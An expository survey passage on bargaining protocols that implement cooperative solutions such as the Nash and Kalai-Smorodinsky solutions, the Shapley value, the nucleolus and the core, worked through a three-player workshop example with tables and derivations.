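Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn vary how far players can retreat from their opening claims. Both players state a claim, then bid resistance as in Moulin's auction. The player who bids less resistance proposes a compromise. The other player can accept it or pursue their own claim in an ultimatum, which fails with a probability equal to the proposer's resistance.

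Suppose that neither player can revise their claim, so a proposer must either insist on their own claim or concede the other's. As in the example of Harsanyi's model, let player 1 claim 0.8 of the pie and player 2 claim 0.5. Player 2 will accept 0.2 if player 1's resistance is at least 1 − √0.2/√0.5, about 0.367. Player 1 will accept 0.5 if player 2's resistance is at least 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. Player 1 can therefore bid 0.37, which is enough to impose the claim of 0.8. Player 2 can then become the proposer only by bidding 0.37 or less, which is below the 0.375 needed to impose the claim of 0.5.

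The player whose claim has the larger Nash product always has this advantage, so the players again end up claiming two thirds and one third, this time without the need for Harsanyi's extra principles of rationality.

If players can revise their claims without limit, modest claims have no advantage. Player 1 would get 0.481 after claiming two thirds, as under the cap, but 0.618 after claiming everything. Both players therefore claim the whole pie, and the rest of the game is Moulin's auction.

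When negotiators face partial limits on revising their claims, they usually reach other divisions. Such limits could apply to a union leader who has promised the members a certain raise, or a diplomat with a narrow mandate. In this model, negotiators with more room to retreat from their claims do at least as well as they would with less, provided their most ambitious claim is as open to revision as before.

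The same economists also add ultimatums to the alternating-offers game. A player who refuses can make a counteroffer or stop the talks with an ultimatum for the whole pie. Before proposing, a player has to spend time building up enough resistance to make the ultimatum unattractive. As this time becomes negligible, the agreed payoffs c1 and c2 satisfy

(percentage fall in c2) / (percentage rise in c1) = (1 − c1)/(1 − c2),

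for a small move along the frontier of reachable payoffs. At the Nash solution the left-hand side would be 1. For the pie, the condition gives player 1 about 0.641, between 0.618 and 0.667. Player 1 needs a resistance of about 0.40 and player 2 only 0.36, so player 1 takes longer to prepare each proposal and bargains like the less patient player.

In all of these protocols, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution appears when the extreme outcomes matter more. Nejat Anbarci and John Boyd's version of Nash's demand game can also yield it. If the demands are incompatible, the talks break down with a fixed probability b, and otherwise a coin toss decides whose demand takes effect. A player who deviates from an agreed division does best by demanding everything. With payoffs scaled so that the whole pie is worth 1 to each player, the player gains from this unless the agreed division already gives them at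 least (1 − b)/(1 + b). In the pie example, the even split is an equilibrium only if b is at least 0.333, and the Nash division only if b is at least 0.268. The threshold for the Kalai-Smorodinsky division is 0.236, the lowest of any division.

### What the bids measure

However, extreme consequences are not enough to produce the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In Peitler's protocol, each player proposes a division and a separate probability for every player. If the proposals differ, the one whose probabilities have the higher total goes to a vote. Anyone who refuses it dictates the outcome with the probability stated for them, and with the remaining probability everyone gets the disagreement payoff.

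In the pie example, the players agree on (0.75, 0.25), with stated probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5. These equal what the division is worth to each player, and they add up to 1.25. No division gives the players a higher total payoff, so any proposal whose probabilities have a higher total must include one that exceeds what that player's share is worth, and that player will refuse. The protocol therefore yields the *relative utilitarian* solution, which maximises the sum of the players' payoffs, measured as fractions of their aspiration levels. Moulin's auction gives both players the same fraction because it uses a single probability for whoever refuses.

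Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, note that economists have adapted Moulin's approach to other solutions, including Nash's. So a theorist can design a protocol that reaches the Nash solution even though refusal leads to a dictator. Serrano's contrast explains why these two protocols differ, but changing what the bids measure can offset it.

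Echenique and Núñez's *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (2026) describes a protocol that uses no payoff numbers. Player 1 offers a set of outcomes. Player 2 picks one of them or replies with another set, at least as large, from which player 1 must choose. Suppose they are dividing the pie and player 1 offers player 2 any share up to m. Player 2 can take m, or reply with the equally long range of shares from 1 − m to 1, from which player 1 will choose 1 − m for player 2. Player 2 therefore gets the larger of m and 1 − m, so player 1 does best to offer m = 1/2, which splits the pie evenly. Player 2's risk aversion has no effect because the protocol measures an outcome by how many others a player likes less, and the square root doesn't change that.

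With more than two players, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can be inefficient. Goel and Krishnaswamy give an example in which three players can reach (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), or any lottery among these. The solution gives each player the same fraction of their aspiration level, which here means 0.6 each, although the third player could get 0.7 without reducing the others' payoffs. Goel and Krishnaswamy's protocol maximises the smallest payoff, then the next smallest, and so on, which gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.7).

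They also point out that Moulin's result, like most others of this type, assumes that each player's best outcome leaves the others with nothing. This holds when players divide a pie, but not when two neighbours share a lawn, because the outcome one neighbour likes best can also benefit the other. For problems like the lawn, they knew of no comparable protocol except one for the Nash solution.

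## Dividing a group's gains: the Shapley value and the nucleolus

The three-player protocols so far divide something that only the whole group can produce. In the workshop, however, the owner and both workers make 60, but the owner and just one worker can make 54. Two solution concepts each give a single division for games like this. The Shapley value gives the owner 38 and each worker 11, while the nucleolus gives the owner 54 and each worker 3. Theorists have found protocols for both, which differ mostly in what happens after somebody turns down an offer.

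### The Shapley value

Suppose the players arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount their arrival adds to the group's worth. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each player the average of these amounts over all possible orders. In the workshop, player 1 is the owner.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
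| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 54 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 6 | 54 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 54 | 0 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 38 | 11 | 11 |

For n players, the formula is

Sh_i = Σ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that includes player i. The fraction is the probability that the players who have arrived just after i comes in are exactly those in S.

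Shapley derived this from four conditions:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to the worth of the grand coalition.
- Symmetry: players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, coalition by coalition, each player's payoff in the combined game is the sum of their payoffs in the two games.

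Only one rule meets all four conditions, because every TU game can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of simple games in which the conditions fix each player's share. In each simple game, a particular group makes 1 when all its members are present, and nothing otherwise. Outsiders get nothing by the dummy condition, and members split the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. The workshop is 54 times the simple game for {1, 2}, plus 54 times the one for {1, 3}, minus 48 times the one for all three players. By additivity, player 1 gets 27 + 27 − 16 = 38 and each worker gets 27 − 16 = 11.

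Additivity is the condition that least resembles bargaining, since people who negotiate two deals together may well trade one off against the other. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that it can be replaced by requiring a player's payoff to depend only on what that player adds to each coalition. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this still determines the Shapley value. This version is closer to the protocols, where players get what they add because the others could carry on without them.

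### A refused proposer may have to leave

Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Value* (1996) gives the best-known protocol for the Shapley value. In each round, one active player, chosen uniformly at random, proposes a division of what the active players can make together, and the others accept or refuse in turn. If all accept, the game ends. If anyone refuses, everyone stays for another round with probability ρ, and with probability 1 − ρ the proposer leaves with only their individual worth and the others continue without them.

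The proof is simplest when ρ = 0, so that a refused proposer always leaves. With two active players, the responder gets only their individual worth by refusing. The proposer therefore offers that amount and keeps the rest. Since each player is equally likely to propose, on average each gets their individual worth plus half of the gain from cooperating, which is the Shapley value for two players.

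Now suppose the result holds for every group of fewer than n players. If player i proposes to a group of n and somebody refuses, the others bargain without i, and player j expects Sh_j(N without i). Player i offers each of them exactly that. These offers add up to v(N without i), so i keeps v(N) − v(N without i), which is what i adds to the group. Before the draw, player j therefore expects

(1/n) × [v(N) − v(N without j)] + (1/n) × Σ Sh_j(N without i),

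where the sum runs over the other players i. This is the Shapley value again. In a random order of arrival, each player is equally likely to come last. If j is last, j adds v(N) − v(N without j). If i is last, j's contribution is the same as if i did not exist.

In the workshop, players 2 and 3 can make nothing without the owner, so the owner proposes (60, 0, 0). If player 2 proposes and is refused, players 1 and 3 are left with 54 and expect 27 each, so player 2 proposes (27, 6, 27). Player 3 likewise proposes (27, 27, 6).

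When ρ is above 0, refusing player i's offer is worth

ρ × (j's average payoff with everyone present) + (1 − ρ) × (j's average payoff without i)

to player j. Vidal-Puga (2003), in *A bargaining approach to the consistent value for NTU games*, reproduces these equations. At ρ = 0.9, the owner has to offer each worker 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 instead of nothing.

| Proposer | Refused proposer always leaves (ρ = 0) | Refused proposer leaves one time in ten (ρ = 0.9) |
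|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 60, 0, 0 | 40.2, 9.9, 9.9 |
| Player 2 | 27, 6, 27 | 36.9, 10.5, 12.6 |
| Player 3 | 27, 27, 6 | 36.9, 12.6, 10.5 |
| Average | 38, 11, 11 | 38, 11, 11 |

The average doesn't change with ρ because the factor 1 − ρ cancels when one solves for it. But the proposals get closer together as ρ rises, so the random choice of proposer matters less.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove more generally that for every ρ below 1, the average payoffs in a stationary equilibrium are the Shapley value if the game is *monotonic*, meaning that a coalition is never worth less than a smaller coalition inside it. The result can fail in other games. Suppose the second worker gets in the way, so that all three players together make only 50. With ρ = 0, player 2 would have to offer the others 27 each to get their agreement. That is 54 in all, more than the 50 available, so player 2 would rather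 make an offer that will be rejected and leave with nothing. The average payoffs are then 34.7, 9 and 9, while the Shapley value is 34.7, 7.7 and 7.7.

Krishna and Serrano showed in 1995 that the stationarity condition can be dropped if ρ is at most 1/(n − 1), which is 1/2 for three players. The threshold is the same as in Shaked's example because, in both cases, a responder's hope of getting nearly everything next time can support many divisions when ρ is above it. If ρ is close to 1, proposing brings little advantage and a proposer is unlikely to be excluded after one refused offer, but the uniqueness result needs stationarity. Dropping that condition with three players requires ρ to be at most 1/2, so a refused proposer is excluded at least half the time.

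Serrano stresses that players who leave take their resources with them, and that a refused offer has no effect on later bargaining. These two features let a player's contribution to each coalition determine the result. The result also depends on the proposer being the one who leaves. Suppose instead that after a refusal a random draw removes any one of the players, not necessarily the proposer. Refusing is then worth 18 to the owner and 9 to each worker, and the proposer also keeps the remaining 24. On average the players get 26, 17 and 17. So a theorist who uses the protocol to argue for the Shapley value has to explain why only the proposer should have to leave after a failed offer.

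### Buying the others out

The first protocol for the Shapley value, in Gul (1989), *Bargaining Foundations of Shapely Value*, resembles a series of company takeovers. In each period, a random draw picks two players and decides which one offers to buy the other's resources. A player who accepts takes the money and leaves, and the buyer then controls both sets of resources. At the end of each period, the remaining players collect a small income in proportion to what their resources can produce. They discount the future by a factor δ.

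In the workshop, suppose δ is close to 1 and the owner has bought out player 2. The owner can make 54 without player 3 and 60 with player 3. The next proposer offers the other only what waiting is worth to them, so on average they split the extra 6 equally, and the owner gets 57 and player 3 gets 3. If instead one worker has bought out the other, the buyer and the owner can make nothing separately, so they get 30 each.

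The players initially expect 38, 11 and 11. A deal between the owner and player 2 raises their combined expected payoff from 49 to 57, and each gains 4 on average.

| First meeting | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 42 | 15 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 42 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 and 3 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Average | 38 | 11 | 11 |

The workers gain by combining, even though they produce nothing without the owner, because the owner then has to deal with a single seller of labour.

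Some mergers leave the merging pair worse off. If three players must all agree before they can divide a pie, each expects a third of it. If two of them merge, only two players remain and the pair expects half, less than the two thirds they expected separately. Gul therefore needs *value-additivity*, meaning that no merger may reduce the total that the merging players expect, as measured by the Shapley value of the game that remains. The workshop would violate this condition if the owner and one worker could not make at least 30 together.

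Gul stated the theorem for efficient stationary equilibria, assuming that every meeting in such an equilibrium ends in a deal because waiting wastes output. Hart and Levy (1997), in *Efficiency Does Not Imply Immediate Agreement*, found a counterexample with eight players. Two of them own identical technologies, and each of the other six owns one unit of raw material. A unit is worth 1 to anyone who can combine it with a technology, and a second technology adds nothing. If the two technology owners meet in the first period (probability 1/28), the group does better if they don't make a deal, because a supplier who meets someone at random is more likely to meet a technology owner when the technologies have separate owners.

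The theorem therefore has to refer to equilibria in which every meeting ends in agreement. Hart and Levy's example leaves open whether an efficient *equilibrium* could include a failed meeting, so it doesn't show that the original wording is false. Gul replied in 1999 that immediate agreement is efficient if the game is *convex*, which means that a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Value-additivity is still needed, because the three-way pie is convex and merging at every meeting is not an equilibrium there.

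*Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2016) removes Gul's restrictions on strategies by adding a deadline. The players meet and buy each other out as before, but they collect nothing until the last period, when each remaining player gets the worth of the resources they control. One can then solve the game backwards from the end.

| Number of periods | Player 1 expects | Each worker expects |
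|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 |
| 2 | 32 | 14 |
| 3 | 35 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 36.5 | 11.75 |
| limit | 38 | 11 |

With a single period, there is a one-in-three chance that the two workers meet and nothing is produced. With two or more periods, the players' expected payoffs total 60, and each further period halves their distance from the Shapley value.

This result needs a stronger condition than Gul's, that no merger raises the expected payoff of anyone outside it. Value-additivity only rules out mergers that help outsiders on balance. McQuillin and Sugden give a five-player example that satisfies Gul's conditions but not the stronger one. The players' Shapley values are about 14, 7, 7, 10 and 10, but with a distant deadline player 1 expects about 0.44 less than its Shapley value, and players 4 and 5 each expect about 0.20 more. Three of the ten possible first meetings end without a deal. So the Shapley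 value can be an equilibrium outcome of Gul's game even when the version with a deadline leads to a different outcome. Under the stronger condition, every stationary equilibrium of Gul's own game also leads to the Shapley value.

### Paying for the right to propose

In the protocols above, the players get the Shapley value only on average. In Hart and Mas-Colell's protocol with ρ = 0, a worker can get anything from 0 to 27. Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, in *Bidding for the Surplus*, replace the random draw with bids, so everyone gets their Shapley value every time.

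Each player names an amount they would pay each of the others for the right to propose. A player's net bid is the total they offer the others minus the total the others offer them. The player with the highest net bid pays what they promised and then proposes. If anyone rejects the proposal, the proposer leaves and the others start a new round of bidding.

In equilibrium, player i bids to player j the difference between j's Shapley value with i present and without i. In the workshop:

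- Player 1 bids 11 to each worker, because a worker gets 11 with the owner and nothing without.
- Player 2 bids 38 − 27 = 11 to player 1 and 11 − 27 = −16 to player 3. A negative bid is a demand for payment.
- Player 3 bids 11 to player 1 and −16 to player 2.

All three net bids are zero, so the payoffs are the same whoever wins. If player 1 wins, the workers get 11 each as bids and nothing more, and player 1 keeps 38. If player 2 wins, player 1 receives 11 and then 27, player 3 pays 16 and then receives 27, and player 2 is left with 60 − 54 − 11 + 16 = 11.

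This works because the Shapley value has balanced contributions, meaning that any two players gain equally from each other's presence. The result covers every subgame-perfect equilibrium without a stationarity condition, because a player leaves after each refusal and the game must end. It requires only zero-monotonicity, which means that a player who joins a coalition adds at least what they could make alone. The 2001 published version of *Bidding for the surplus* also covers weighted Shapley values and, with modified rules, games that violate this condition.

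Bargaining can lead to the Shapley value even if a refused proposer doesn't have to leave for good. Permanent exclusion may seem unrealistic, and Ju (2012), in *Reject and renegotiate*, points out that people who leave a political party often found a new one, and sometimes rejoin the old one on new terms. All three of Ju's variants still lead to the Shapley value. In one, the first refused proposer can unite everyone who was refused later and make an offer to the group that reached an agreement. Suppose the others refuse player 2's offer in the workshop. Players 1 and 3 agree on how to share 54, and player 2 then offers their representative 54 to bring the two sides together. That leaves player 2 with 6, the same as from an acceptable offer at the start. However, Ju also notes that earlier work with David Wettstein found other renegotiation rules that lead to completely different divisions.

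Eyal Winter's 1994 protocol uses demands instead of full proposals. The players take turns naming the payoff they require for joining a coalition, and a coalition can form once its worth covers its members' demands. An early player can demand no more than they add to the players still to come, since those players could otherwise form a coalition without them. Winter's result applies to convex games, so it doesn't cover the workshop, where the first worker adds 54 and the second adds only 6.

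| Protocol | Condition on the game | Equilibria covered | Match with the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Mas-Colell | monotonic | stationary ones, or all if ρ ≤ 1/(n − 1) | on average |
| Gul | value-additive and strictly superadditive (any two separate coalitions gain by merging) | stationary ones in which every meeting ends in a deal | on average, as δ approaches 1 |
| McQuillin and Sugden | no merger helps an outsider | all subgame-perfect ones, if ties follow a fixed rule | on average, as the deadline recedes |
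| Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein | zero-monotonic | all subgame-perfect ones | exact in every play |
| Winter | convex | subgame-perfect ones | on average |

### When payoffs can't be transferred one for one

The Hart and Mas-Colell protocol doesn't require transferable utility, since a proposer can name any payoffs the active players can reach. A theorist can therefore apply the same rules to games that lack it and see what they produce.

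Suppose that when the owner and player 2 work without player 3, the owner has to pay player 2 in goods that are worth only half as much to player 2 as they cost the owner. The pair can then reach payoffs satisfying x1 + 2x2 ≤ 54, while all other coalitions can still transfer payoff one for one. With ρ = 0, the owner takes 54 when proposing and player 2 takes 27 when proposing, so their expected payoffs are 27 and 13.5. Player 3 can therefore offer player 2 only 13.5 and keep 19.5.

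| Proposer | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 27 | 6 | 27 |
| Player 3 | 27 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| Average | 38 | 6.5 | 15.5 |

Player 2 loses 4.5 to player 3, although nobody uses the inefficient form of payment in the final agreement. These averages are the *consistent value*, which Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen defined in 1989. When each coalition can trade payoffs at some fixed rate, one converts the payoffs at that rate and then computes the consistent value as one would the Shapley value, from smaller coalitions to larger ones. Hart and Mas-Colell's protocol leads to the consistent value for every ρ.

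If the rate changes along a coalition's frontier, as in the pie example, the average payoffs depend on ρ. At ρ = 0, each player has an even chance of taking the whole pie, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. Both would prefer the Nash division, worth 0.667 and 0.577. At ρ = 0.9 the average payoffs are 0.664 and 0.576, and they approach the Nash bargaining solution as ρ approaches 1. In general, the payoffs approach a consistent value, which consists of one efficient payoff point for each coalition. If each coalition's frontier is replaced with the straight line or plane that touches it at that point, and the value is calculated as if payoffs traded at those fixed rates, the result is the same set of points. Vidal-Puga notes that every such game has at least one consistent value, but some have several.

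The same protocol yields the Shapley value when utility is transferable, the Nash bargaining solution when only the whole group can produce anything, and the consistent value in general. Hart and Mas-Colell also prove that, within a certain class of variations on their procedure, any that gives the Shapley value in games with transferable utility must give the consistent value in games without it.

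*The Procedural Value* (de Clippel, 2002) shows that the class of games matters by making a small change to the protocol. Each set of active players has a fixed number of rounds. A refusal in the last round removes the proposer, while a refusal in an earlier round leads only to a new draw for proposer. In TU games the result is still the Shapley value. In the pie example, the players get 0.5 each on average from the last round. In the round before, player 1 would offer a payoff of 0.5 and keep 0.75, and player 2 would offer 0.5 and keep 0.707, which raises the averages to 0.625 and 0.604. With many rounds, player 1 gets about 0.630, closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 0.618 than to the Nash share of 0.667. This limit is known as Raiffa's solution. We can therefore infer little from a protocol's success with the Shapley value about its results when, for instance, the players differ in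 their attitude to risk.

Vidal-Puga extends the protocol to players who belong to groups such as unions. The players first negotiate inside each group by Hart and Mas-Colell's rules. One group then makes a proposal to the others, and if they refuse it, the whole proposing group risks exclusion. With transferable utility, this leads to the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players in groups. If the two workers form a union, the owner and the union get 30 each, so each worker gets 15 instead of 11.

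### The nucleolus

Under the Shapley value, the workshop's owner and one worker together get 49, which is 5 less than they could make without the other worker. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler defined in 1969, is designed to keep such shortfalls as small as possible.

The *excess* of a coalition at a given division is the sum of its members' payoffs minus the coalition's worth. (Many textbooks use the opposite sign.) The *nucleolus* is the division of v(N) that makes the smallest excess as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Every game with transferable utility has exactly one nucleolus. If some division leaves no coalition with a negative excess, the nucleolus does too.

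In the workshop, player 2's excess is x2, and the excess of the owner and player 3 is 60 − x2 − 54 = 6 − x2. These add up to 6, so the smaller one is largest when both are 3, which gives x2 = 3. By the same argument x3 = 3, and the owner gets 54. No other coalition has an excess below 3, so the nucleolus is (54, 3, 3). Each worker gets half of the 6 they add to the other two, and the 54 added by the first worker to join does not affect the split. The Shapley value gives each worker 11 because it also counts the order in which that worker arrives right after the owner and adds 54.

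In 1975 A. I. Sobolev showed that the nucleolus can also be derived from axioms. It is the only single-valued solution that satisfies symmetry, a scale condition like Nash's and a form of consistency, the axiom behind Krishna and Serrano's exit rule. In this form, the players who remain can still work with those who left, for the agreed payment. If player 3 leaves the workshop with 3, players 1 and 2 have 57 to divide. The owner could still make 54 with player 3 and pay out the agreed 3, so the owner's fallback is 51. Player 2's fallback is nothing. Splitting the remaining 6 equally gives the owner 54 and player 2 the same 3 as before.

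### Renegotiating with the largest claimant

Serrano's 1995 protocol for the nucleolus uses this consistency property and applies to bankruptcy problems, in which creditors' claims add up to more than the estate. In the associated cooperative game, a coalition is worth what is left of the estate after the other creditors have been paid in full, or nothing if paying them would use up the estate. Robert Aumann and Maschler discovered in 1985 that the nucleolus of this game explains the divisions the Talmud recommends for such problems.

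For two creditors, the Talmud's rule is the *contested-garment rule*. Each concedes to the other any part of the estate they don't claim, and they split the rest equally. If one person claims all of a garment and another claims half, the first gets the uncontested half and half of the remainder, or three quarters in total, and the second gets one quarter.

In Serrano's protocol, a creditor with the largest claim proposes a division. Each of the others, in turn, either accepts their share and leaves or refuses it. When a creditor refuses, that creditor and the proposer pool their current shares and divide the total by the contested-garment rule. The proposer brings the resulting share to the division with the next creditor who refuses.

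Serrano writes the workshop as an estate of 60 with claims of 60, 6 and 6. Suppose the owner offers both workers 3. If player 2 refuses, he and the owner divide the remaining 57, with claims of 6 and 60. Player 2 concedes 51, the owner concedes nothing, and they split the contested 6 equally, so player 2 gets 3, the same as he was offered. Both workers therefore accept, and the owner keeps 54.

| Owner's offer to each worker | What the workers do | Final division |
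|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both refuse and get 3 | 54, 3, 3 |
| 3 | Both accept | 54, 3, 3 |
| 5 | Both accept | 50, 5, 5 |

The owner can't gain by offering less than 3 and loses by offering more, so the only equilibrium outcome is the nucleolus.

The bankruptcy game differs from the workshop in what the owner can get alone. An owner with a claim of 60 against two claims of 6 can count on 48, whereas the owner of the workshop makes nothing. This doesn't change the nucleolus, but it changes the Shapley value from (38, 11, 11) to (54, 3, 3), so Hart and Mas-Colell's protocol would give the same division as Serrano's if the players bargained over the estate. The large gap between the two solutions in the workshop comes entirely from how they treat an owner who can't produce alone. In 1993 Serrano found a protocol for all three-player superadditive games (those in which separate coalitions never lose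 by merging), which include the workshop.

It matters who proposes because only the largest claimant has a reason to care about every payment. Suppose player 2 proposes instead. Under the contested-garment rule, the owner can always hold player 2 to 3, whatever player 2 proposes, so player 2 is indifferent about how the other 57 is divided. They might propose (54, 3, 3), but (51, 3, 6) is also an equilibrium outcome. The owner accepts 51, because refusing would mean dividing 54 with player 2 and getting 51 again, and player 3 accepts 6. When the owner proposes, every unit overpaid to a worker comes out of the owner's share.

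The argument also depends on the nucleolus of a bankruptcy game being monotonic in the estate, so a larger estate never reduces anybody's share. A proposer who overpays one creditor has less left to divide with the others and so can't gain. In other games the nucleolus can give a player less when there is more to divide. A proposer might then profit by giving something away, and Serrano says this has made it difficult to extend protocols based on consistency.

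The bargaining may produce little of the result, because the contested-garment rule is already the nucleolus for two creditors and the players do not choose it. In the workshop example, the rule determines the whole result. A creditor claiming 6 against another claiming 60 gets 3 whenever the amount to be divided is between 6 and 60, so the owner's offer hardly matters.

One of the Talmud's own cases, an estate of 200 with claims of 300, 200 and 100, illustrates the protocol more fully. The largest claimant keeps 75 and offers 75 to the creditor claiming 200 and 50 to the creditor claiming 100. If the creditor claiming 200 refuses, that creditor and the proposer both claim the whole 150, and each gets 75. If the creditor claiming 100 refuses, that creditor concedes 25 of the 125 to be divided and gets half of the remaining 100, which is 50. These amounts depend on what the proposer keeps,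 so the contested-garment rule doesn't fix them in advance. Under the protocol, self-interest leads the proposer to a division that agrees with the rule for each pair of creditors.

The protocol therefore reduces only the step from two players to many to individual choices. One could try to reduce the two-person rule as well. If each side could fall back on the part the other concedes, and a coin toss decided who made a final offer, the owner and player 2 would get 54 and 3 on average from their 57. Hart and Mas-Colell's protocol uses such a draw to produce its equal split between two players. But somebody would still have to enforce the concessions, and a creditor who bargains hard has no obvious reason to concede anything.

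Serrano later generalised the two-person renegotiations to obtain the *kernel*, which Morton Davis and Maschler introduced in 1965. The kernel compares players in pairs. For players 1 and 2, one finds the most that player 1 could gain, or the least they would lose, by joining a coalition without player 2 and paying its other members what they get now. One then does the same for player 2. A division is in the kernel if these two numbers are equal for every pair, except when a player already gets only what they could get alone.

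In the workshop, the owner's best coalition without player 2 is with player 3, and that coalition would gain 54 − x1 − x3 = x2 − 6. Player 2's best option without the owner is to work alone, which would change their payoff by −x2. The two are equal when x2 = 3, so the kernel contains only (54, 3, 3). The kernel always contains the nucleolus, but in games with more players it can also contain other divisions. The kernel's definition seems to require comparing one player's gains with another's, which is suspect if payoffs are utilities. Serrano's 1997 protocol yields the kernel in stationary equilibria, which suggests that the kernel can be interpreted without such comparisons.

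## Coalitions that can walk away: the core

The Shapley value gives the workshop's owner and player 2 together less than they could make by leaving player 3 out. The *core* is the set of divisions of v(N) that give the members of every coalition S at least v(S) in total, so that no coalition can gain by leaving.

In the workshop, the owner and player 2 must get at least 54 of the 60, so player 3 can get at most 6. By the same argument, player 2 can get at most 6. The workers make nothing without the owner, so the only other condition is that neither gets less than 0. The core therefore contains every division in which x2 and x3 are between 0 and 6 and the owner gets the rest, between 48 and 60. The nucleolus, (54, 3, 3), is in the middle of the core, and the Shapley value, (38, 11, 11), is outside it.

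The idea of the core goes back to the economist F. Y. Edgeworth in 1881. The argument for it has always been that people make offers and counteroffers and can leave for a better deal. The definition of the core contains no offers, so Perry and Reny (1994) set out to model this process in *A Noncooperative View of Coalition Formation and the Core*.

### Reaching all of the core

Suppose that the same player always proposes a division, which takes effect unless some coalition would rather leave and share what it can make alone. If the owner proposes, the outcome is (60, 0, 0), a corner of the core, because the workers can make nothing without the owner. If player 2 proposes, x2 is always 6, because if player 2 asked for more, the owner and player 3 would have less than 54 between them and could leave. Neither version reaches (54, 3, 3), which is also in the core.

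Serrano finds the same difficulty across the many protocols for the core. To get every core division as an equilibrium, theorists have to neutralise the advantage of moving first. Some do this by drawing the proposer at random or by using stationary equilibria. Others take the proposals from outside the game, from extra players or from an existing status quo.

Perry and Reny instead drop the fixed order of moves. Time is continuous in their protocol, and players can make or accept proposals at any moment. If somebody proposes (40, 10, 10), the owner and player 2 would get 50 together, so the owner can suggest that the two of them take 43 and 11 instead. Because time is continuous, the owner can always do this before the first proposal takes effect. A core division such as (50, 5, 5) leaves no room for such a counterproposal, since the owner and either worker already get 55 together.

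For *totally balanced* games, the stationary equilibria of this protocol yield exactly the core divisions. A game is totally balanced if its core is non-empty and stays non-empty whichever players are removed. The workshop qualifies, since the owner and one worker can divide their 54 in any way. The condition fails in a game where any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can make 1, all three together still make only 1, and adding player 4 to the three raises the total to 2. The division (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0) is in the core, but without player 4 the core is empty, because any division of the 1 leaves some pair with less than it could make. The condition covers smaller groups because some players may leave first, and the rest then need a settlement of their own.

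Continuous time is an idealisation. With separate rounds, refusing a proposal delays agreement, and a proposer can exploit that. Outsiders can also get in the way. If the owner and player 2 are about to abandon (40, 10, 10), player 3 stands to lose 10 and would like to stop them. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, concludes that a protocol can yield exactly the core divisions if it restricts what outsiders can do about a proposed coalition or ensures that the coalition's departure doesn't hurt them. Roger Lagunoff's 1994 protocol does neither in some cases, so players like player 3 can stop a deal that the definition of the core assumes will go through.

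### A random proposer who can invite anyone

These protocols are designed to produce the whole core. Other work starts from a plausible way of bargaining and derives the division that results. Suppose that in each round one of the three players is drawn at random and proposes a coalition and a division of its worth. If all its members accept, the coalition forms, the game ends, and anyone outside gets nothing. If a member refuses, payoffs are multiplied by δ and there is a new draw. Okada (2014), in *Cooperation and Institution in Games*, solves this protocol for an employer and two identical workers, which is the workshop example with general numbers.

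Let V1 be the owner's expected payoff before the draw and V each worker's. In a stationary equilibrium, refusing an offer is worth δV1 to the owner and δV to a worker, so a proposer has to offer them these amounts. Every coalition that produces anything includes the owner and at least one worker, so the proposer only has to decide whether to invite the second worker, who adds 6 and has to be offered δV.

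- If δV is below 6, every proposer invites everybody. The three players are then in the same position and expect 20 each, so δV is 20δ. This is consistent only if δ is below 0.3.
- If δV is above 6, nobody invites the second worker. Solving the equations for this case at δ = 0.9 gives the owner 39.6 and each worker 7.2, which is consistent because 0.9 × 7.2 is 6.48. Above δ ≈ 0.91, however, the two workers compete so hard for one place that δV would drop below 6.
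- If δV is exactly 6, proposers don't mind either way and can randomise. This is the equilibrium for every δ above about 0.91.

In the last case V = 6/δ. The owner keeps 48 when proposing, whether they hire one worker or two, and gets δV1 otherwise, so

V1 = (1/3) × 48 + (2/3) × δV1, which gives V1 = 48/(3 − 2δ).

At δ = 0.99 the owner expects 47.06 and each worker 6.06. These add up to 59.18, which is 0.82 less than the full 60. The group loses 6 each time a worker misses out, so this happens with probability 0.82/6, or about 14% of the time, and the full group forms the other 86%.

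| δ | Owner expects | Each worker expects | Chance that all three work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 39.6 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 43.6 | 6.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 47.1 | 6.06 | 0.86 |
| 0.999 | 47.9 | 6.01 | 0.99 |
| limit | 48 | 6 | 1 |

Proposers sometimes leave out a worker, even though they would do just as well by inviting both. This occasional exclusion holds the workers' price down to what they add. If proposers always invited both and paid each 6, a worker would sometimes be the proposer and keep 7.4, and so would expect about 6.5 on average. Waiting a round would then be worth 6.4, and the workers would refuse 6. As δ rises, a smaller and smaller chance of exclusion is enough.

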